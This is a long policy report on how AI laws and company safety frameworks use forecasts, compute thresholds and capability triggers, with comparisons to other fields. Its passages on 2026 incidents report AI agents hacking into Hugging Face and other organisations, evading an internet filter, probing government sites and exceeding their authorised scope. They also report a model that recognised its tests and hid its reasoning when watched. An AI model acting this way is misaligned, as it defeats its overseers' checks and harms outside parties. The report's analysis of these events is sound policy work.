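Neither postponement came from a mistaken forecast of AI capabilities, and neither government claimed that AI had advanced more slowly than it expected. Both laws regulate particular uses of AI, and a tool that rejects job applicants unfairly can do harm whether or not more powerful systems arrive when forecast.

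EU legislators allowed two years for institutions to put in place the standards, guidance and supervisors that the first high-risk duties needed, which was too little time. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, also lobbied openly for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. The recitals mention consultations with stakeholders but don't show how much influence these companies had. Opponents of the Act could also cite the missing standards, which were a real obstacle, as a respectable reason for delay.

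Pressure from industry is easier to see in Colorado. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation between groups that wanted more regulation and those worried about its cost. Technology companies warned that the law would drive businesses out of the state. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* recounts a federal legal challenge to the law. The law's ambiguity also played a part, since many people feared that lawyers would exploit it. But the legislature removed the duty of care altogether, which a shortage of time can't explain.

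Technological change did affect the Omnibus in one place. Tools for making intimate images with AI had spread since 2024, causing a harm legislators had not foreseen, so they added a ban on such images.

So far, the problem has been closer to dates that change too easily than to dates that lock governments in. A company that began impact assessments early to prepare for Colorado's law paid for something the state no longer requires, while a competitor that waited saved the money. This resembles Kydland and Prescott's example of people who build on a flood plain because they expect the government to protect them. Companies that expect another postponement have less reason to prepare, and when few of them are ready, governments have more reason to postpone.

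### The EU's compute threshold

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, separately from high-risk uses. The rules for general-purpose models are the part of the Act that deals most directly with advanced AI. Providers' duties began in August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them.

A general-purpose model falls under stricter rules if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the developer learns that it will. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce any risks that could affect the EU as a whole, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

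The compute threshold allows for exceptions in both directions. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that does. This is a sensible way to handle an unreliable proxy, but the Commission has to find dangerous models below the threshold itself, because only developers of models above it have to notify the Commission.

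The Commission can also change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a measure that fills in or amends limited parts of a law. Under the procedure, which the Omnibus restates, Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. Either can revoke the power at any time. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them objects. A revision can therefore take effect within months of the Commission adopting it, whereas moving the high-risk dates took more than eight months from proposal to law. The Omnibus's recitals contain no reason to change the figure.

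### Thresholds in the United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set a reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, because even a relatively small one might help someone design a pathogen. Developers above either threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights and how the model performed in safety tests. The Commerce Secretary could update the technical conditions.

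The order lasted less than 15 months, until President Trump revoked it on his first day in office. The revocation ended the whole order, including the parts that had nothing to do with compute, so it isn't evidence that 10^26 was the wrong number.

State law still uses this number. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish information about it before release and report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They choose most of the framework's content, but the state can fine them for failing to follow it.

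SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise the legislature every year, starting in 2027, on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. The department can't change the threshold itself. This gives legislators more control than the EU's procedure does but makes a quick correction less likely.

New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26 operations and is due to take effect in January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 identified large developers by how much they had spent on computing power. Amendments in 2026 kept the compute threshold but replaced the spending test with the $500 million revenue test, bringing the law closer to California's.

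The California report by Bommasani and colleagues recommends combining training compute with other measures for most purposes when setting thresholds. It distinguishes thresholds based on the developer, the cost of training, the model's abilities and its effects in use. Training compute is the most attractive measure of cost, partly because it separates the few developers with very large budgets from everyone else. But it can't show whether a model will be dangerous, how many people will use it or how well its developer has protected it.

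A revenue test spares small companies heavy paperwork, but the report casts doubt on thresholds based on a developer's general size, because a company's size doesn't determine how influential its models are. In California, a well-funded startup with a powerful model and little revenue would not have to publish a risk framework. This may be acceptable if the purpose is to spread the cost of regulation fairly, but it is a serious gap if the purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, since a startup's model could do as much damage as a large company's.

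### How far a fixed threshold drifts

If training efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs C FLOP at the start needs C/gᵗ after t years. Suppose a capability needs 10^25 FLOP when a law takes effect. If efficiency improves threefold a year, it needs 10^25/27, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, three years later. At sixfold a year, it needs 10^25/216, or about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

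These rates are plausible, but nobody knows the true one precisely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (range: five to 14 months). That is an improvement of about 2.8-fold a year (range: 1.8 to 5.3). The table shows the slow end of this range alongside the two rates above.

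| FLOP needed for the same capability | 1.8-fold a year | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| After one year | 5.5 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| After two years | 3.0 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| After three years | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

After three years, the slowest and fastest rates in the table give results that differ by a factor of 36. A legislature could correct for drift by lowering the threshold on a schedule, but the schedule would itself be a forecast. The estimate by Ho and colleagues is also based on how well models predict text, and the compute needed for dangerous abilities such as finding software flaws may have fallen at a different rate.

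The drift puts a given capability within reach of more developers without bringing them under the law. If training a model at the threshold costs $27 million, threefold annual progress reduces the cost of training an equally capable one to $1 million after three years, even if computing prices stay the same. The tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds equals about two years of progress at this rate, or 15 months at the sixfold rate.

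The largest training runs are also growing. If they double every six months, they grow 64-fold in three years. A threshold that only the largest models exceed at first will then cover many models well behind the leaders. The Commission would have to raise the threshold to keep targeting only the most advanced models, but lower it to keep targeting the same capability.

The AI Act's wording favours raising the compute threshold. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, a standard that rises as AI improves. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer because a better model exists. Leaving the threshold unchanged is a compromise between tracking the most advanced models and covering all dangerous ones. It would miss some models that were trained with less compute but are as capable as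 the leading models of 2024, and it would cover some newer models that are no longer near the frontier.

The Commission can address some of the models the threshold misses by designating them individually, which is more precise than lowering the threshold for everyone. This works best if the Commission is already following the developer. It could easily overlook a small team that matches an older frontier model's capability at a thousandth of the original cost, particularly since that team has no reason under the presumption to contact the Commission.

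### A forecast inside the EU's Code of Practice

The EU also asks developers for forecasts directly. Independent experts wrote its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. The Code's safety chapter applies to models under the stricter rules.

Under this chapter, a developer divides each major risk into tiers, usually according to what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than its current model has reached. The developer must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or forecasts made jointly with other companies. It must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

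The estimate doesn't trigger any duty. If a developer expects to reach a tier in 2028 but its tests show in 2027 that a model has reached it, the safeguards for that tier are due in 2027. A mistaken forecast therefore affects whether the developer is ready, but it doesn't directly make the rule too strict or too lax, as a mistaken date trigger would.

Suppose the next tier requires security that takes 12 months to build. A developer that expects to reach the tier in 18 months might start building in month 6 and finish just in time. If its model reaches the tier in month 9, the security will be nine months late, and the developer will have to withhold the model, protect it with weaker security or break its commitment. If the model reaches the tier in month 30, the security will be ready a year early, and the developer will have paid for a year of upkeep it didn't need.

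An error of this size would not be surprising. Extending METR's time-horizon trend to a month's work gave dates a year apart, depending only on the starting year. A developer that took the Code seriously would forecast a range and prepare for the earliest date in it. In the example, starting at once would reduce the gap from nine months to three. Comparing the forecast with the time needed to build safeguards is more useful than the forecast alone because it shows when work has to start.

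A developer could also deliberately choose a late date to justify spending less now. Having to explain its assumptions makes this harder, and the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, can compare estimates from several companies. The public mostly can't make this comparison, because developers send their full frameworks to the office but only have to publish summaries, and only when publishing them would help reduce the risks.

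The Code is less binding than the Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act but can show compliance in other ways. The European Union lowered the Code's status in the Omnibus, which describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and removes the Commission's power to approve them through a formal implementing act. Developers can still rely on a code that the Commission considers adequate. But a company that doesn't sign the Code has no duty under it to produce a forecast, even if its next model is the one most likely to reach a higher tier.

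## What have AI companies done when their own triggers were reached?

AI companies began writing capability triggers into their safety frameworks in September 2023, and their models have since reached some of them. The companies usually introduced the promised safeguards when these were manageable. Anthropic had also made a much more demanding promise, to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, but withdrew it before it had to keep it.

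METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds. Nine gave conditions for halting the deployment of a model and eight for halting its development, but only six gave both. All twelve provided for later changes. California can now fine a developer for not following the framework that state law requires, but for most of this period only staff, customers and critics pressed companies to comply. Their record shows how well companies keep to their capability triggers when almost nobody outside can enforce them.

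### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Its models were then at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks designed to reveal early signs of self-replication. Anthropic would then have to protect the model's weights so well that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them. It could release the model only if thorough testing by experts found no risk of catastrophe. If it could not meet these standards in time, it would pause.

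Anthropic expected the ASL-3 requirements to become relevant within a year or two, and activated them 20 months later. At first, its policy said in a footnote that catastrophic risks from other companies' models would not make the same risks acceptable in its own. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, the original policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

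Anthropic changed other parts of the trigger before any model reached it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in 2024 the company changed self-replication from a trigger to a "checkpoint", which would lead only to more testing and faster preparation. It had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not justify ASL-3. It also began testing models every six months instead of every three, because frequent deadlines had left too little time for good tests. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below.

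Anthropic also keeps a public log (Anthropic, 2026), in which it admitted in 2024 that it had broken some of its own rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late and, in some tests, had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The delay did little harm, but leaving out those techniques is more worrying because it can make a model seem further from a threshold than it is.

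### Why "cannot rule out" became the working trigger

The 2024 version also changed what triggers the safeguards. Anthropic had previously specified its tests in advance, but now it had to make the case that a model was still far enough below the threshold. If it couldn't, the safeguards were required, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

That case soon became hard to make. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), called the usual safety case of the time an "inability argument". Testers give a model increasingly hard tasks until it fails, then conclude that it cannot do the dangerous thing. The argument works only while testers can devise tasks that models fail. METR had spent months writing AI research tasks that take human experts a full working day. Models already did about as well on them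 as the experts did in their first two hours, and Painter thought models might soon master the tasks completely.

But passing such tests doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, so there is a range of capability in which a developer can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the writing of version 3.0, calls this the "grey zone". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post giving his own views, he explains that Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

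Other companies had the same difficulty. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. The researchers also found that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so reassuring results have become weaker evidence of safety.

Whether a developer should act on so little evidence depends on what action is required. Suppose a company cannot rule out a capability but thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that the model has it. By the logic of the earlier example, a safeguard is worthwhile if it would prevent harm more than 20 times its cost if the model has the capability. Filters that block advice on biological weapons could easily meet this standard. A pause of several years by a single company might not, especially if its competitors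 carried on and the pause prevented little of the harm.

### What the early activation cost

The main ASL-3 safeguard for users was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that screen conversations for dangerous requests. Karnofsky describes the work this required across the company. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep updating them. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who should get exemptions, and made sure that partners selling the models applied the same rules. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy. But he is unsure whether this was worth the effort, which could have gone into weaker protection against a wider range of misuse.

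He is more doubtful about the policy's effect on security. It focused attention on protecting model weights, particularly by limiting how much data could leave the company's systems. He worries that this drew effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected Anthropic against a wider range of attacks.

Staff also disagreed about what the security standard required. Some thought that even skilled employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic revised the policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers. It explained that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that a method of bypassing the safeguards was more likely to give many people dangerous advice. This argument is reasonable,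 but the episode also shows that a company that writes its own commitment can make a safeguard easier just when it has to meet it.

A small developer might find early activation much harder. Someone at a frontier research company with fewer than 30 employees told Painter that meeting the higher security levels might require the whole team to stop other work and focus on security. A false alarm could set such a company's research back by months. But Painter had also seen these commitments lead companies to hire more security and safety staff, because managers realised that a lack of safeguards could delay their next model.

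### Why Anthropic withdrew the pledge

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's official reason was that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Karnofsky puts more weight on flaws in the policy's design. People generally understood the next levels to require protection against hackers backed by foreign states. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting it to similar effect. Staff could either attempt ambitious projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and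 hope that the requirement did not take effect soon.

This also put pressure on the people judging the models. Finding that a model had crossed the line could have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky expected little public benefit in return, because outsiders would probably see a pause without clear evidence of danger as crying wolf. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements, but he is a senior employee there and so not an independent witness.

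One threshold in the old policy was already causing difficulty. It required Anthropic to produce a detailed case about the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own once the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but conceded that it was becoming harder to be confident and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It still published a sabotage risk report, as it had promised to do for its stronger models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. This supports Karnofsky's complaint that the threshold was hard to apply, but also a less charitable reading, that Anthropic abandoned the threshold when it could barely claim to be below it.

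The remaining threshold for AI research is met if AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much compute and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, the gain in one year would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

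In July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) made this test harder to meet. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest pace the company saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly to the research. The change could matter soon, because the pace METR estimated in November was about twice Anthropic's historical rate, which might have been enough under the April wording.

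Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. It will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models have contained the risk, it will also match their safety measures, pausing if necessary. It now publishes regular reports on its models' risks, as well as a list of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments.

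Time inconsistency only partly explains Anthropic's withdrawal, because nobody knew how to protect its weights from states when Anthropic promised to do so. Karnofsky had doubted from the start that a company could do this if AI advanced quickly. He supported the commitment anyway, partly because he expected companies to resist anything unachievable and partly because he hoped they would "figure something out".

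### Was it ever a firm promise?

Karnofsky writes that the old policy only implied a commitment to pause, and that Anthropic had always been free to revise it. He accepts that the company was responsible for giving a stronger impression. Anthropic's own documents support the stronger reading. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its 2023 response to the British government, described the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable feature. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called itself a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying that people should hold the company to it.

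Some people had never believed Anthropic's policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, reacted to version 3.0 by saying he had been right to call the policy empty. A reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online discussion, asked where he had said so beforehand. An earlier post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, had already argued that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic would not in practice pause to wait for sufficient safeguards.

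Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to prefer it on balance. They thought Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and use the exception for competitors, or drop the pledge openly. Using the exception would have given the company a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. But Williams and Freund point out that breaking a pledge would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps government action, while a report in which the company admits to high risk and justifies deployment anyway will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without becoming more open. They suggest that Anthropic could have kept some inexpensive promises, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

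Some critics think the withdrawal discredits the strategy of if-then commitments. Around 2023, people worried about AI could ask governments for immediate limits, such as liability for harm or restrictions on data centres, or they could ask companies and governments to agree on what they would do later. Much of the money and talent went into the second approach, through organisations that test models and teams that write company policies. These critics argue that the commitments took the place of real policy, and that the most important one was withdrawn as its conditions came close to being met. They would now campaign for limits that take effect immediately.

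They are right about Anthropic's pledge, but it is much harder to show that the alternative would have worked better. Governments did not adopt direct limits on AI development in those years either, and a pause in 2023 would have given up safety research on models that posed little danger. Testing is also useful without commitments. The SAFE AI Act draft is in effect an if-then commitment with an outside enforcer, although Congress has not passed it.

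### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. METR quotes the framework's definitions of two levels. A model is "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards before deploying the model and suitable security while developing it. A model is "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

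As a precaution, OpenAI applied its High level to biology in 2025 and to cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. As with ASL-3, this meant adding safeguards, and the company could still sell the product.

The framework also has its own exception, added in 2025, under which OpenAI might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without them, according to a podcast episode on slowing AI (Rodriguez, 2026). In February 2025, Painter already thought it very likely that developers would want to cross their own red lines because others had. He preferred that they say so openly, because a government that hears several companies admit they can't keep to a limit alone has a clear reason to impose it on all of them.

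GPT-6 Astra was the first real test of the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the unreleased model and paused internal work on it that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. The pause was consistent with the framework, which requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

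It is harder to say whether OpenAI met the standard for release, because the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. Rodriguez reports that Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Their doubts were about Astra's behaviour rather than the capabilities covered by the Critical rating. METR lists three dangers for OpenAI's framework, and a model that disobeys its developer is not among them, so a poor result on behaviour would not by itself have reached a threshold.

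### The halts of July to September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work that summer, and incidents contributed at least as much as written thresholds. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Rodriguez instead says OpenAI halted because it had found Astra to be extremely good at hacking and wanted to improve its security and run more tests. Both explanations could be true, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI would have stopped for so long without the attack.

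The September halt is easier to explain because two press accounts give an incident as its cause. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press connected the pause with earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

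Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its policy, which still had no cyber threshold, did not require either step. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of the policy had dropped a passing reference to cyber operations. Anthropic had said in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

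| What stopped | What came before | Written threshold involved? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: internal Astra work without stronger controls | OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities | Yes |
| OpenAI, August: some training for two weeks, largest run until 28 August | Attack on Hugging Face and concern about Astra's hacking ability | Possibly |
| OpenAI, September: training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Agents evaded controls and probed government websites | None reported |
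| OpenAI, September: planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | None reported |
| Anthropic, summer: external cyber tests and riskier training environments | Models broke into three organisations | No |

In the last OpenAI case, reported in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), a test result stopped a release, as it would under a capability trigger. But the test measured whether the model stayed within its limits, not how capable it was. Most of the other halts also followed models doing something without permission. A framework that measures only capability will miss this kind of warning. Companies could add thresholds for behaviour, and the EU's Code of Practice already allows them to include a model's tendencies when they define risk tiers.

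These halts also weaken the claim that companies never stop voluntarily. But they either lasted weeks or have no reported length, and they came after public embarrassment, when continuing might have harmed the companies more than stopping. The pause in Anthropic's old policy, by contrast, could have lasted years and might have been required before anything had visibly gone wrong.

### From voluntary triggers to binding ones

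Some of these problems would remain if a government took over enforcement. A regulator's testers would face the same grey zone as a company's, and would have to choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting for proof. A law that copied the company standards for the highest levels would also require safeguards that nobody can yet build. Outside testers would at least be free of the commercial pressure that Karnofsky describes, if the developer did not choose or pay them.

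Anthropic withdrew its pledge because its rivals had not made the same one, and a law that covered every frontier developer would remove much of that reason. A national law would only partly solve the problem, because developers in other countries could carry on. The voluntary record can't show whether Anthropic would have paused under a law that bound its rivals too, or whether a government would enforce a long halt against companies so important to the economy.

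Binding rules would also be harder to correct. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Some changes weakened its promises, but others fixed mistakes, such as a testing schedule that led to worse tests. A legislature could not have made so many corrections in that time.

Supporters of voluntary frameworks always hoped the frameworks would lead to law. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early post in their favour, argued that companies' promises would not be enough but would make regulation easier by showing what was practical. This has partly happened, since the laws in California, New York and the EU all draw on the frameworks. But Karnofsky has found that policymakers care a great deal about whether a safeguard would slow the industry down, and are much more willing to require what companies already do. He knows of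 no law that has come close to requiring a pause. The link between the policies and the law is also weaker than it appears, because Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document.

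## What happened when other fields wrote forecasts or triggers into law?

Most triggers in AI laws and company frameworks are too recent to have succeeded or failed, but other fields have relied on forecasts and thresholds for decades. Four of the cases below involve binding rules: California's electric car mandate, American biofuel quotas, Medicare's automatic fee cuts and the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The fifth involves central banks, which made public promises that nobody could enforce.

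### California's electric car mandate

In September 1990 California's air quality regulator, the Air Resources Board, ordered the seven largest carmakers to start selling zero-emission vehicles, which at the time meant battery cars. These vehicles had to make up 2 percent of each company's cars and lightest trucks in model years 1998 to 2000, 5 percent in 2001 and 2002, and 10 percent from 2003. A "technology-forcing" rule like this one requires a product that companies cannot yet sell at a competitive price, in the hope that they will develop it.

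The board needed a forecast of when electric cars would be ready and took it largely from General Motors. *The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate* (Collantes and Sperling, 2008), which drew on about 50 interviews with people involved, found that officials took electric cars much more seriously after General Motors unveiled a prototype in January 1990 and announced that it would sell one within a few years. The board's staff cited the prototype as evidence that good electric cars should be available by 1998. The announcement also made it hard for carmakers to argue that the technology wasn't feasible. Carmakers and oil companies mostly fought other parts of the package that year, partly because they could oppose the mandate later, when the board reviewed it every two years.

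The reviews corrected the forecast. According to Vergis and Mehta in *Technology Innovation and Policy*, a panel of battery experts found in 1995 that the batteries available in time would not give cars the range and performance buyers wanted, and that better types such as lithium-ion were about 15 years away. The panel was about right, since electric cars began to reach the commercial market around 2010. The independent experts the board relied on in 1995 were much more accurate than the carmaker's publicity it had relied on in 1990.

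In 1996 the California Air Resources Board dropped its zero-emission vehicle requirements for 1998 to 2002 but kept the 10 percent requirement for 2003. In return, the carmakers agreed to put more than 1,800 cars with advanced batteries on the road between 1998 and 2000. The board's *Updated Informative Digest* describes two later relaxations of the 2003 requirement. From 1998 a large carmaker could meet six of the ten percentage points with very clean petrol cars, and from 2001 it could meet another two with hybrids and similar vehicles. This left a requirement for between 4,450 and 15,450 zero-emission vehicles starting in 2003, according to the board's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026).

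The board had added the credits for hybrids to make compliance easier. General Motors and DaimlerChrysler then sued, arguing that these credits amounted to fuel economy rules, which federal law does not let states make. In June 2002 a federal judge temporarily blocked the mandate for model years 2003 and 2004, and in 2003 the board postponed the percentages to 2005.

The 2003 version relied on another optimistic forecast. Carmakers could choose an alternative path, under which the board expected the industry to produce 250 fuel-cell cars by 2008, 2,500 from 2009 to 2011, 25,000 from 2012 to 2014 and 50,000 from 2015 to 2017. Vergis and Mehta, writing in about 2011, still described fuel-cell cars as not commercially available. But this time the board let carmakers replace up to half of the fuel-cell cars with battery cars, and planned for an expert panel to report before the board set the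 requirements for 2009 onwards.

The original rule limited how much a wrong forecast could cost, because a carmaker could pay a $5,000 fine for each electric car it failed to sell. Averaged over every car the rule covered, the fine would have been at most $100 per car under a 2 percent requirement and $500 under a 10 percent requirement. Companies that took the dates seriously may have lost the most. Vergis and Mehta report that some overinvested because they expected the standard to stay in force. The Public Policy Institute of California (2007) argued that the repeated changes also left businesses unsure of future demand, which may have slowed innovation.

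The mandate still achieved something. Carmakers placed over 4,000 battery cars in California between 1998 and 2003, according to the California Air Resources Board's *2003 Zero Emission Vehicle Program Changes* (2004), and later sold more than a million of the cleaner petrol and hybrid cars that earned partial credit. Government funding for electric and hybrid vehicle programmes rose from $18 million in 1990 to $100 million in 2000. The annual number of American patents related to electric vehicles fell by about one a year before 1991, then rose by an average of 20 a year from 1992 to 1998.

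The timing suggests that the mandate helped, but France and Japan were promoting electric cars in the same years. Vergis and Mehta conclude that the mandate played a driving role, but that nobody can determine how large it was. The Public Policy Institute of California, however, found that the mandate had done little to make companies improve the cost or performance of battery cars.

Opinions also depend on when people look. The California Energy Commission (2026) reported that zero-emission vehicles, including plug-in hybrids, made up 19.1 percent of new cars sold in the state in the second quarter of 2026. Electric cars alone made up 16.6 percent, compared with 5.8 percent nationally. But California also subsidised buyers and chargers. Legal Planet's *How Much Credit Can California Take for the Electric Vehicle Revolution* (2023) reports that University of California researchers who reviewed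 the state's policies could not separate the effect of any one programme.

The state never fully controlled its mandate, because it needs federal permission to set standards stricter than the national ones. The UC Davis Electric Vehicle Research Center (2026) notes that Congress and the President revoked that permission in June 2025. Congress could also override a binding state rule on AI.

### Quotas for a fuel that barely existed

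In 2007 Congress required oil refiners to buy yearly quotas of cellulosic biofuel, which is made from the fibrous parts of plants. Nobody was yet producing the fuel on a commercial scale, and Congress wanted to create an industry.

The law set a quota of 500 million ethanol-equivalent gallons for 2012. It also required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to estimate production each year, and allowed it to reduce the quota to that estimate if production would fall short. For 2012 the agency estimated 10.45 million gallons, about 2 percent of the quota, according to Quimbee's *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency*. Congress had overestimated what the industry could produce by a factor of almost 50, and the agency could correct nearly all of the error without a new law.

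The remaining dispute was over the EPA's own estimate. The agency had projected 8.65 million gallons before conversion to ethanol, a quarter more than the 6.9 million projected by the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics office. The American Petroleum Institute, which represents the oil industry, sued. In January 2013 the D.C. Circuit (2013), a federal appeals court, overturned the estimate because the EPA's method "did not take neutral aim at accuracy".

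The judges accepted that Congress wanted to push the industry forward (summarised in the Climate Litigation Database's *American Petroleum Institute v. EPA*). But they thought the law called for an accurate projection rather than "deliberately indulging a greater risk of overshooting" (quoted in *D.C. Circuit Reviews EPA's 2012 Renewable Fuel Standard Rule*).

When a rule depends on an official forecast, the regulator may have good reason to lean towards one kind of error, as Karnofsky does when he recommends a buffer below a dangerous capability. People can see the buffer and argue about its size if it is part of the rule, but if officials build it into the forecast, nobody outside can tell whether they are being cautious or are wrong.

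The overestimate increased the amount of fuel refiners had to buy, although other companies were supposed to make it. California's mandate was a stronger way to force a technology because the companies it covered could at least work on the cars themselves. The court also rejected the agency's figure a year after the agency had set the quota, when 2012 was already over and refiners had spent the year planning around it.

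The court left in place one part of the rule, the EPA's refusal to lower the larger quota for all advanced biofuels. The agency had reasoned that other advanced biofuels could make up for the missing cellulosic fuel. Lowering the cellulosic quota therefore did not automatically reduce the total amount of advanced biofuel that refiners had to buy.

### Central banks' unemployment thresholds

After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks held interest rates near zero and made public statements about future rates to persuade people that they would stay low, a practice called forward guidance. The US Federal Reserve first gave dates, saying in August 2011 that it would probably not raise rates before mid-2013. It then changed the date to late 2014 and later to mid-2015, as the Los Angeles Times' *Fed to tie interest rate to job gains* recounts. The date moved by two years in less than a year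 and a half.

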